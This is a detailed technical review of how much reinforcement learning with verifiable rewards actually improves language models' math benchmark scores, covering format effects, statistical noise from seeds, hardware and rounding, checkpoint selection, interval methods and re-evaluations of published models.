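In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues looked for the same change inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the activity in one layer of a language model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the layer's activity, and researchers interpret it by checking which text activates it most.

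A separate autoencoder for each stage of training would give each stage a different dictionary. Du and colleagues instead trained one dictionary of 12,288 features on activity from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 13 points between step 0 and step 600 of RL. They could then measure how much a feature f changed:

Δ_f = mean activation of f after RL − mean activation of f before RL.

Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the model's output. RL strengthened features for arithmetic operators, the LaTeX symbols that begin and end a formula, paragraph breaks, and the start of a reasoning step. It weakened features for connecting phrases and for objects and units named in the problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps, which fits the idea that models learn format first.

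Du and colleagues call the strengthened features "formatting scaffolding." The term fits paragraph breaks and LaTeX symbols, but it fits arithmetic operators less clearly, because a model that writes out more of its calculations may also get more of them right.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) similarly finds, in two other Qwen models, that RL mostly reweights features the model already has, whereas fine-tuning on written solutions adds many new ones. Reweighting existing features could improve either format or reasoning, so accuracy scores are still needed to distinguish between the two.

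In Du and colleagues' runs, most of the early gain came from changes in answer format. After RL on GSM8K, the model gained 23 points on GSM8K under strict scoring and 5 under lenient scoring. On MATH-500, which it hadn't trained on, it gained 13 points under strict scoring and 3 under lenient scoring. Across five training runs, the change on MATH-500 under lenient scoring ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4.

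To test whether the strengthened features cause the format change, they then added these features directly to the starting model's activity without any training, a method called steering. The table gives percentages, with 95% intervals for the lenient scores.

| Model | Strict score | Answers in the required wrapper | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0 | 9.2 | 27.5 (20.3 to 36.1) |
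| Starting model with steering | 19.2 | 60.0 | 33.3 (25.5 to 42.2) |
| After RL | 17.5 | 53.3 | 30.8 (23.3 to 39.6) |

Steering reproduced the change in format very well, and adding random directions did not. The result is much weaker evidence about reasoning, because the intervals under lenient scoring overlap almost completely. According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of RL's performance gain, but these scores don't match that figure, since steering did slightly better than RL on all three measures. The scores are also consistent with a test of only 120 questions, which would be too few to measure the recovered share precisely.

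Longer training produced a clearer improvement. After a further 2,000 steps, the lenient score had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, the strict score from 5.0% to 40.8%, and the share of answers in the wrapper from 10.8% to 98.3%. About 30% of the strict gain remains under lenient scoring. Chang and colleagues also found that longer training helped. In one of their runs, the lenient gain grew from 1.7 points at step 100 to 5.2 at step 300.

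In another of Du and colleagues' comparisons, giving the starting model worked examples in the prompt matched nearly all of RL's gain on GSM8K but only about a third of its gain on the harder MATH-500. With no examples in the prompt, RL raised GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 76.0%. The starting model reached 74.8% with examples, 1.2 points below the RL-trained model. On MATH-500, the starting model scored 36.0% without examples and 45.2% with them, still 16.2 points below the RL-trained model's 61.4%.

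### Worse compliance with other formats

A model that learns to box its answers may keep doing so when a user or another harness asks for a different format. Chang and colleagues tested this with five pairs of training runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each pair with its own random seed. One run in each pair requested and rewarded boxed answers, and the other did the same for answers written after four hash signs. They then tested every model on GSM8K with both requests.

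Before RL, the model put a number after the hash signs in 95.5% of its responses when the prompt asked for it. After training with boxes, that rate fell in four of five runs, by 35.3, 69.8, 35.9 and 74.4 points, and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth. Nearly all the responses without the hash signs had a box instead, including 1,038 of 1,041 in the worst run. The same four models also got worse with two other wordings of the request. By contrast, the models trained with hash signs still used boxes in at least 99.5% of responses when asked.

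The loss can turn a gain into an apparent failure. These are the strict scores for the first pair of runs, in percent:

| Model | Prompt asks for hash signs | Prompt asks for a box |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.7 | 91.7 |
| Trained with hash signs | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| Trained with boxes | 56.4 | 92.3 |

An evaluator who asked for hash signs would report a gain of 14 points for one model and a loss of 21 for the other. If the evaluator asked for boxes, both models would gain less than 1 point. Under Math-Verify, matching the requested format to the training format made almost no difference on GSM8K.

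A separate experiment shows how easily a model acquires such a habit. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on two sets of solutions that differed only in the marker before the final answer, with no format instruction in the prompts. The model trained on solutions with hash signs never gave a correct boxed answer when asked for one, although it scored 56.2% under lenient scoring. The model trained on solutions with boxes almost never gave a correct answer after hash signs. Both models also lost about 15 points of accuracy under lenient scoring, so the fine-tuning changed more than the marker.

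RL doesn't always cause this loss. Before RL, OLMo-2 followed requests for JSON and XML, two common formats for structured data, in over 97% of its responses. RL with either format didn't reduce its use of the other in any of three pairs of runs. But high compliance before training isn't enough to prevent the loss, since Qwen2.5-7B started at 95.5% and still showed it.

RL can also teach a model what kind of answer to put after the marker. GSM8K answers are plain numbers, whereas MATH-500 answers include fractions, negative numbers and algebraic expressions. Chang and colleagues tested three hash-trained Qwen2.5-7B models on MATH-500 with prompts that asked for hash signs. Under strict scoring, the models' scores changed by −1.2, +11.0 and +15.8 points. Under Math-Verify, their scores fell by 6.8, 11.0 and 8.2 points.

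The responses of the first of these models suggest why. On the 180 problems whose answer is not a non-negative whole number, it wrote only digits after the hash signs 159 times after RL, compared with 3 times before. Correct answers after the hash signs fell from 87 to 13. In one response, the model correctly derived and boxed −50, then wrote 50 after the hash signs. In another, it boxed 6 + 9i, then wrote 69. When prompted to box its answer instead, the model scored 1.4 points higher under Math-Verify than before RL.

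## Small benchmarks, random seeds and hardware

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, RL on MATH problems raised scores by only 0 to 2.2 points when the starting model already boxed its answers. Chance can easily produce gains of that size on a small benchmark. One more correct answer on AIME adds 3.3 points, and a model's score can rise or fall by several points when the harness reruns it with a different seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

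### Two sources of noise in one score

Suppose a benchmark has n problems, the model solves problem i with probability p_i, and the harness samples k answers to each. The score depends partly on which answers the harness happened to draw. It also depends on which problems the exam's writers happened to set, because another n problems of the same kind would have suited the model better or worse. Together these give the score a variance of

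Var(score) = (1/n) [Var(p_i) + E(p_i(1 − p_i))/k].

The first term measures how much the model's chance of answering correctly varies between problems, and the second measures the randomness from sampling its answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise. Increasing k reduces only the prediction noise.

Take 30 problems, an average p_i of 0.3 and a Var(p_i) of 0.11, which describes a model that nearly always solves some problems and hardly ever solves others. The average of p_i(1 − p_i) is then 0.3 − (0.11 + 0.3²) = 0.10. The standard errors, in points, are:

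| Answers per problem | From sampling alone | From sampling and the choice of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 6.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.1 |

On a benchmark of 30 problems, a reported score of 30% has a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 42%, even with 64 answers per problem. More seeds would hardly narrow it, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of problems.

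At k = 1, the two terms always add up to the average times one minus the average, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Greedy decoding removes the seed noise but doesn't make the score more precise, because every p_i becomes 0 or 1, Var(p_i) rises to 0.21, and the standard error stays at 8.4 points.

Someone who cares only about these 30 problems can ignore the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are all published in advance. But RLVR papers use AIME as evidence of mathematical reasoning, so the larger figure, which includes that uncertainty, is the appropriate one. It may be somewhat too large for AIME, because the formula treats the problems as a random draw, while the exam's writers deliberately arrange them from easy to hard. Exams from two different years therefore probably differ less than two random sets would.

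### Comparing models problem by problem

A gain is a difference between two scores, and much of the noise can cancel if both models answer the same problems. A hard exam lowers both scores. If q_i is the trained model's chance of solving problem i, then

Var(gain) = (1/n) [Var(q_i − p_i) + (E(p_i(1 − p_i)) + E(q_i(1 − q_i)))/k].

Suppose both models have the variances of the previous example, and their chances of answering correctly have a correlation of 0.9 across problems. Then Var(q_i − p_i) is 0.022, whereas an unpaired comparison, which treats the models as if they had been tested on different problems, uses 0.11 + 0.11 = 0.22.

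The table shows how this affects the standard error of a gain on 30 problems. The last column gives the number of problems an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the true gain is 3 points. That requires a standard error of 3/2.8, or about 1.1 points.

| Comparison | Answers per problem | Standard error on 30 problems | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 1 | 11.8 | about 3,700 |
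| Unpaired | 64 | 8.6 | about 1,900 |
| Paired | 1 | 8.6 | about 1,900 |
| Paired | 64 | 2.9 | about 220 |

Collecting 1,900 AIME problems would take more than 60 years of exams, and collecting 220 would take about seven. Pairing or averaging alone helps only modestly, because each reduces only one of the two sources of noise. The estimate of 220 also depends on the assumed correlation, and rises to about 600 if the correlation is 0.7.

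Wang's measurements on real models follow the same pattern. For a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect only differences of at least 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also derives a rule of thumb from more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per problem, the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score (8.6 and 8.4 in the earlier example).

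The benefit of pairing can be larger for models with a common origin. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. In an unpaired analysis, the difference between the runs was indistinguishable from noise. A paired analysis put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, still below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

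Benchmarks of hard problems also need such numbers when models solve some problems and fail others, as models that score 30% on AIME do. The luck of sampling and of problem selection then affects the score as it would on any other test. Wang accepts an exception for a famous open problem, because a model can't guess its way to the right answer and one success would be convincing.

A paired analysis needs each model's result on each problem. Readers who have only two published averages, and developers who copy the starting model's score from an earlier paper, can calculate only the unpaired standard error of the gain. On AIME with 64 answers per problem, that is roughly three times the paired standard error. Publishing per-problem results would make the paired analysis possible and takes almost no extra work.

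### How much scores vary between seeds

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured seed noise by running nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, changing only the seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but these figures are almost certainly the gaps between the lowest and highest runs.

A standard deviation of 15 points isn't possible from independent sampling on AIME. With one answer to each of 30 problems, the standard deviation is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and only if the model has an even chance on every problem. The same paper's results table, based on ten seeds, gives standard deviations mostly between 3 and 7 points on AIME 2024 and never above 8.9. The caption of the seed figure refers to variation of up to 15% without calling it a standard deviation. That number is consistent with the range from lowest to highest score, since 20 runs with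 a standard deviation of 4 points typically span about 15.

On MATH-500, the same ceiling on the standard deviation from sampling is 2.2 points, and most of the table's entries are below it. But the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three runs. Sampling alone is very unlikely to produce that much variation, so something else probably differed between those runs.

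Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks because they found that the average is very unstable with one or two runs and much steadier with ten. The noise falls smoothly with the square root of the number of runs, so ten is not a special threshold. Their 1.5B distilled model has a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME 2024, which gives a ten-run average a standard error of 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is 2.1 points, so a gain must exceed 4.2 points to be significant, even as a claim about these 30 problems alone. With 64 runs of each model, a gain of 1.7 points would be enough.

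*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives standard errors on AIME 2024 of 1.8 points with 16 answers per problem, 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64. These figures must cover sampling noise alone, because the choice of problems would keep the standard error at several points however many answers were drawn. Readers can easily mistake them for the whole uncertainty. The 13.5-point gain reported for the 7B model on this exam is convincing even when the choice of problems is counted, because it is more than four times the 2.9-point standard error of the paired example.

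All these runs vary the evaluation seed, which changes the answers drawn from a fixed set of weights, but not the training seed, which changes the weights themselves. Wang compared models that differed only in training seed and, on one question-answering benchmark, found statistically significant differences between pairs of them more often than expected by chance. A precise evaluation can therefore show that one trained model beats its starting model, but not that repeating the training would give the same result. Showing that requires several training runs, which take far more compute than several evaluations.

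### Clusters and harnesses

Hochlehnert and colleagues also evaluated the same models on five compute clusters with different GPUs and memory. Even after averaging over several seeds, AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for a 1.5B Open-RS model and 6 points for DeepSeek's 7B distilled model.

Seed noise probably explains part of the 8-point gap between clusters. If each cluster's score is an average of the paper's usual ten runs, and single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the best and worst of five clusters will typically differ by about 4 points even with no hardware effect. The 8-point gap is also the largest among several models, and chance alone would make the largest gap bigger than a typical one. The experiment makes a hardware effect plausible but doesn't measure its size precisely.

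There is less evidence on harnesses. The same group ran two models through two evaluation libraries, lighteval and evalchemy, with three seeds each and the same settings. The 1.5B distilled model scored 26.6% with both. S1.1-7B, which was fine-tuned on written solutions, scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. The paper describes such differences as generally 1 to 2 points, but this one is 4.5. The gap is between 20 and 16 correct answers out of 90, which could be chance. Harnesses can still change scores through their templates and answer extractors.

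### Rounding errors

Hardware can affect a score because computers round numbers, and the rounded result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Most evaluations use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. In BF16, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 and 1 first and then 0.0027 gives 1, because each small number is rounded away. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the order in which it adds them depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (how many problems the harness runs at once).

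Such errors matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, earlier titled *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*) gives an example. In one run, the model gave the token "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. In another run of the same problem, "know" was ahead. Under greedy decoding, the two solutions differ from that token onwards.

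Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four), and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. FP32 is a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
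|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The paper's abstract describes the first figure as a 9% variation, which understates the spread. For twelve configurations with that standard deviation, the best and worst scores must differ by at least six of the 30 problems, or 20 points. A greedy score in BF16 looks exact because it has no seed, but this spread shows that on AIME it can be as noisy as a single sampled run.

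The distilled models vary more on AIME, probably because their much longer solutions contain more near-ties between candidate tokens. If RL has lengthened a model's solutions, its greedy score could therefore be noisier than the starting model's.

Averaging over samples largely solves the problem. When Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 in BF16 and varied the batch size and number of GPUs, the standard deviation of AIME averages across configurations was 0.6 to 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem and 0.2 to 0.9 with 64. They attribute this spread largely to limited precision, but Chen and colleagues found about as much from sampling noise alone. With 64 answers, the distilled Qwen model also varied more in FP32 (0.7 points) than in BF16 (0.4). Changing the configuration seems to act much like changing the seed, adding noise without consistently raising or lowering scores.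 The 8-point gap between clusters is harder to explain this way, although those clusters may also have differed in other ways.

Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times and reporting error bars, or computing in FP32 for a single greedy run. Full FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32, and uses 34% less memory than full FP32. Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), these routines slow matrix multiplication by about 20% and give identical results only on one type of GPU. That paper's system, ReproFuse, is meant to give identical results across GPU types.

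These methods help other groups reproduce a score and find out why two harnesses give different scores. They don't make the score a better estimate of the model's ability. A repeatable greedy run on AIME still has the 8.4-point standard error from the first example. For measuring a gain, running both models on the same machines with the same software matters more, because any systematic effect of the setup may then cancel.

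### Reporting the best checkpoint

Developers usually evaluate many checkpoints during an RL run. Reporting the highest score among them biases the gain upward, as does reporting the best score from several temperatures.

Suppose training does not change the model's accuracy, and scores from single AIME runs have a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The table gives the average gain a developer would report by comparing the highest-scoring checkpoint with a single evaluation of the starting model, using the same number of answers per problem for both.

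| Checkpoints evaluated | 1 answer per problem | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The same figures apply to a developer who runs one model with several seeds and reports the best result. Picking the best of five single runs adds 5.6 points on average. This is harder to defend than picking a checkpoint, because all five runs use identical weights.

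In real training the checkpoints do differ, so choosing a good one is reasonable, but using the same evaluation to choose the checkpoint and report its score biases the score. Running the chosen checkpoint again with fresh seeds removes the sampling luck but not all the bias. Some checkpoints happen to suit these 30 problems better than other equally difficult problems, and those checkpoints are more likely to be chosen however many answers the developer samples. Developers can avoid both sources of bias by choosing the checkpoint on other problems, as with prompts and temperatures, or by deciding before training which checkpoint to report. Averaging over several consecutive checkpoints, as Wang did, also reduces the effect of a lucky one.

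### Intervals for small benchmarks

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is approximately normal, but 30 results may not be enough. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this by simulating benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the observed results, were also too narrow.

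For a single model, they recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard correction for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian one starts from the assumption that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After S correct answers to N questions, the accuracy has the distribution

Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S),

and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval.

Replacing the usual 95% confidence interval with Wilson's changes little when a model solves 9 of 30 problems. The usual interval runs from 13.6% to 46.4%, and Wilson's from 16.7% to 47.9%. The Bayesian interval is almost the same as Wilson's. The choice of interval matters much more for a weak starting model. If the model solves none of the 30, the usual interval is 0% to 0%, while Wilson's runs from 0% to 11.4%. Base models do score zero on AIME, so a paper that uses the usual interval could treat the baseline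 as exactly known.

These simple intervals assume one answer per problem. If an evaluator entered 64 answers to each of 30 AIME problems as 1,920 independent results, the standard error in the first example would be 1.0 points instead of 6.1. Bowyer and colleagues offer a better statistical model for questions that come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. It gives each group its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the language model's overall accuracy. In the simulations, it was the only method that gave reliable intervals for grouped questions at every sample size. Repeated answers to one problem also form a group, so the same method could work for them.

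To compare two models on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the correlation between the models' results. The method can also give the probability that the trained model is better. They accept that the usual confidence intervals work well with thousands of questions, so the choice of method matters far less on GSM8K than on AIME.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, ICLR 2026) replaces pass@k and the plain average, avg@k, with a Bayesian estimate of the model's underlying success rate, computed from repeated answers, and an interval around it. If every success rate is assumed equally likely beforehand, a problem with c correct answers out of k gets an estimate of (c + 1)/(k + 2). Ranking models by this estimate gives exactly the same order as avg@k. In simulations and on AIME and other competitions, the ranking stabilized with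 fewer samples than rankings by pass@k.

The method pulls each estimate towards 50%, which can shrink a gain when k, the number of answers per problem, is small. With four answers per problem, averages of 30% and 60% become 36.7% and 56.7%, so a 30-point gain becomes 20 points. With 64 answers, the gain shrinks by only 3%. Users can also start from other assumptions, such as ones based on earlier evidence about a model. *Don't Pass@k* warns that users could cherry-pick these assumptions, and recommends documenting them and reporting the intervals.

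Hariri and colleagues treat a difference between models as meaningful when the models' intervals don't overlap. This rule is more cautious than testing the difference directly. For two ten-run averages with standard errors of 1.5 points each, the 95% intervals separate only when the scores differ by about 6 points, while a direct test needs a difference of 4.2. The rule also ignores that the models answer the same problems. However, an interval based only on repeated answers to fixed problems would keep shrinking as the number of answers per problem grows, and could make a gain on 30 problems look certain when another year's exam might not reproduce it.

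The paired method of Bowyer and colleagues is the better starting point for a claim about reasoning in general, while the approach of Hariri and colleagues is more useful for ranking models on a fixed exam. Neither corrects for selecting a checkpoint that scored well by chance, because the interval is then centred on a score that is already too high.

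## What happened when published models were run again under one protocol

Developers test their models with different prompts, token limits, answer extractors and numbers of seeds, so readers can't safely compare scores from two papers. Running the released models again under one set of rules removes most of these differences. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for 33 models and concluded that RL had added much less than developers claimed. Their results support that conclusion for most of the distilled models, but much less well for base models.

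### The protocol

Each model answered the problems in six mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500, Minerva (272 undergraduate-level problems) and OlympiadBench (675 olympiad-level problems). Every run used the same harness, LightEval, on a type of cloud machine that anyone can rent. Scores are averages over ten seeds for AIME and AMC, and three for the larger benchmarks.

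Hochlehnert and colleagues used the same rule to choose settings for every model, so they tuned a starting model as carefully as the model trained from it. They tuned the temperature and top-p for each model and used the chat template they considered appropriate. They allowed 32,768 tokens per answer, or 4,096 for the Qwen2.5-Math family.

### RL on distilled models

Nine of the RL-trained models start from DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model. For five of them, the table compares the developers' AIME 2024 scores with the new ones. The ± values are standard deviations between single runs, and the last column is the unweighted average of the six benchmark scores.

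| Model | AIME 2024, published | AIME 2024, re-run | AIME 2025, re-run | Average, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.8 | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 48.4 |
| Open-RS1 | 30.0 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 49.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 30.0 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 49.0 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 48.0 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 50.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 53.0 |

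Dang and Ngo (2025) published the Open-RS scores in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* and reported a training cost of $42. The STILL-3 score comes from *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025).

With ten runs of each model, the standard error of a gain is √((s₁² + s₂²)/10), where s₁ and s₂ are the models' standard deviations. DeepScaleR's gain on AIME 2024 is 8.3 points with a standard error of 2.6, so the 95% interval is about 3 to 13 points. Open-RS3's gain is 1.0 point with a standard error of 2.1, so its interval is about −3 to 5 points. Only DeepScaleR's gain is significant, although ten runs can't rule out a small improvement in Open-RS3.

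These standard errors account only for variation between seeds. Under the assumptions of the earlier paired example, also accounting for the choice of problems raises DeepScaleR's standard error to about 3.7 points, and its gain is still significant. The gain would not be significant if the correlation between the two models' chances of solving each problem were only 0.7. But DeepScaleR gained a similar 8.0 points on the 30 new problems in AIME 2025, which is better evidence than any assumed correlation.

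Hochlehnert and colleagues report no significant improvement for STILL-3, but by the same test its 6.0-point gain on AIME 2024, with a standard error of 2.3, would be significant on its own. However, the model gained only 1.7 points on AIME 2025 and 1.0 on AMC, and with about fifty comparisons in this group of models, one such result could easily be due to chance.

A larger re-run suggests that reinforcement learning improved STILL-3 and Open-RS3 little, if at all, on AIME 2024. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) evaluated many of the same models with 32 answers per problem. STILL-3 scored 31.5% and Open-RS3 30.9%, compared with 31.2% for their starting model. If single runs vary as much as they did in the first re-run, the standard error of these gains is about 1.2 points, so a true gain of more than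 2 or 3 points is unlikely for either model.

FastCuRL also succeeded, gaining 7.6 points on AIME 2024, 4.7 on AIME 2025, 7.3 on AMC and 3.0 on MATH-500. Its six-benchmark average is 52.9%, against 53.0% for DeepScaleR. Hochlehnert and colleagues nevertheless describe DeepScaleR as the only model in this group with robust, significant improvements. They set FastCuRL aside because its gain "did not carry over significantly" to AIME 2025, but 4.7 points is 2.3 standard errors by the same seed-only test.

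The nine failures also come from fewer than nine projects. Three of the models are Open-RS variants. Two more, called L1, were trained mainly to write shorter solutions, so nobody should have expected them to score higher.

Light-R1, the only trained model in the 7B distilled group, scored 53.0% on AIME 2024, against 52.3% for its starting model. This difference may not be evidence about RL, because the 7B model may have had only supervised training. In its conclusion, *Light-R1* (2025) credits a curated set of 3,000 examples for improving distilled models of 7B, 14B and 32B, and discusses RL as a separate experiment.

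### Where the Open-RS gain came from

Open-RS3's AIME score fell from 46.7% to 29.7% in the re-run. This is the most striking result, but it accounts for less than half of the missing gain. The table averages the five benchmarks that both papers used.

| Evaluation | Starting model | Open-RS3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and Ngo | 48.9 | 56.3 | 7.4 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 53.6 | 52.7 | −0.9 |

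Open-RS3's gain over its starting model fell by 8.3 points in the rerun, because the starting model scored 4.7 points higher and Open-RS3 scored 3.6 points lower. Dang and Ngo had evaluated their own models with LightEval but copied the starting model's scores from earlier projects.

OlympiadBench is the clearest case. The copied score for the starting model was 43.3%, and the three Open-RS models scored 51.3% to 52.4%, an apparent gain of 8 or 9 points. In the re-run, the Open-RS models scored 51.8% to 53.7%, slightly higher than Dang and Ngo had reported. But the starting model scored 52.4%, so the gain almost disappeared.

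On AIME 2024, by contrast, the problem was the trained model's published score of 46.7%, or 14 correct answers out of 30. All the published Open-RS scores on AIME and AMC correspond to whole numbers of problems, as they would after a single run, although Hochlehnert and colleagues list 32 answers per problem for these models. Even if 46.7% came from a single run, it is 3.7 standard deviations above the re-run average, and chance alone should produce such a score less than once in a thousand runs. The choice of checkpoint or a difference in settings probably contributed too.

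The abstract also combines the best results of two models. Its reported rise on AMC from 63% to 80% came from Open-RS2, and its 46.7% on AIME came from Open-RS3. In the re-run, Open-RS2 scored 73.0% on AMC and the starting model scored 71.5%. A version of the paper with a 2026 conference copyright line still includes both claims and does not cite Hochlehnert and colleagues.

### RL on base models

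RL produced much larger gains when it started from base models. The table gives the results for two 7B base models, with Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of each for comparison.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Six-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 | 32.7 |
| with SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 | 40.3 |
| with LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 | 41.9 |
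| with Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 | 43.4 |
| instruction-tuned | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 | 25.6 |
| with SimpleRL-Zoo | 14.0 | 4.3 | 77.9 | 37.7 |
| with Open-Reasoner-Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 | 43.0 |
| instruction-tuned | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 | 37.2 |

SimpleRL-Zoo raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 12.6 points, and Oat-Zero raised it by 15.1. These gains are too large to be explained by chance on 500 problems. The standard error is about 2.9 points, even for an unpaired comparison that includes the variation from which problems were chosen.

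The re-run also closely matches what Liu and colleagues reported for Oat-Zero. Their 7B model averaged 51.4% on five benchmarks, and it averaged 50.4% on the same five in the re-run. They measured a gain of 24.9 points when they gave the starting model the Qwen-Math template and 13.2 points when they gave it no template. The gain in the re-run was 12.9 points, which supports the smaller figure.

Hochlehnert and colleagues summarize these results more negatively than the numbers warrant. In the caption of the results table, they write that RL-trained methods "do not yield meaningful performance gains", and in the abstract they call the improvements modest. Yet in the main text they report that RL consistently produced statistically significant gains over base models. Their summary fits Open-RS and STILL-3, but it poorly describes a rise from 64.3% to 79.4%.

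They also argue that instruction tuning still works better than RL, except for Open-Reasoner-Zero. The averages don't clearly support this. Oat-Zero averages 1.3 points more than the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and SimpleRL-Zoo averages half a point more than the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Open-Reasoner-Zero leads its instruction-tuned counterpart by 6.7 to 8.9 points on five benchmarks, including MATH-500, where it scores 83.9% against 77.1%. But it is 3.3 points behind on Minerva, so their claim that it wins on all six benchmarks is incorrect.

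More fundamentally, the comparison doesn't separate RL from other training. Dang and Ngo write that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B was itself trained by RL with a reward model, so its lead over SimpleRL-Zoo may reflect a difference between two RL recipes.

The same problem affects the paper's favourable conclusion about supervised fine-tuning. The table lists Eurus-2-PRIME among the supervised models trained from Qwen2.5-7B, but Dang and Ngo list it as an RL-trained model that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the other supervised models learned from solutions written by much stronger models, which gave them information that RL from a base model lacks. Their higher scores suggest that supervised fine-tuning is useful when such solutions are available, but are weak evidence that RL doesn't work.

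### How well the protocol measures base models

Under this protocol, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH-500, or about 17 problems out of 500. Its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%, and the 7B base model from the same series scored 64.6%. The small base model probably scored so low because it often failed to respond to the prompt with a solution, or because it put its answers where LightEval could not find them. A lack of mathematical knowledge is a much less likely explanation.

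SimpleRL-Zoo raised this model's score to 12.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points over three runs. At that score on 500 problems, sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Whatever caused the extra variation, the reported gain of 8.7 points is poor evidence that the model's reasoning improved.

In the second re-run, the problem also appeared in a model that matters more in this literature. Tu and colleagues used a different prompt and answer checker, and a benchmark they call simply MATH, which is probably MATH-500 because they name that set in their other tests.

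| Model | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.7 | 66.7 |
| with Oat-Zero | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| instruction-tuned | 74.7 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| with Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| instruction-tuned | 82.9 | 83.2 |

The two groups' scores agree to within a point on all four models with further training, but differ by 15 points on the 1.5B base model. As a result, Oat-Zero's gain for the 1.5B model is 21.8 points in one re-run and 7.5 in the other. For the 7B model, the gains are 15.1 and 11.5 points. The base models' scores evidently depend much more on the evaluation harness than the trained models' scores do.

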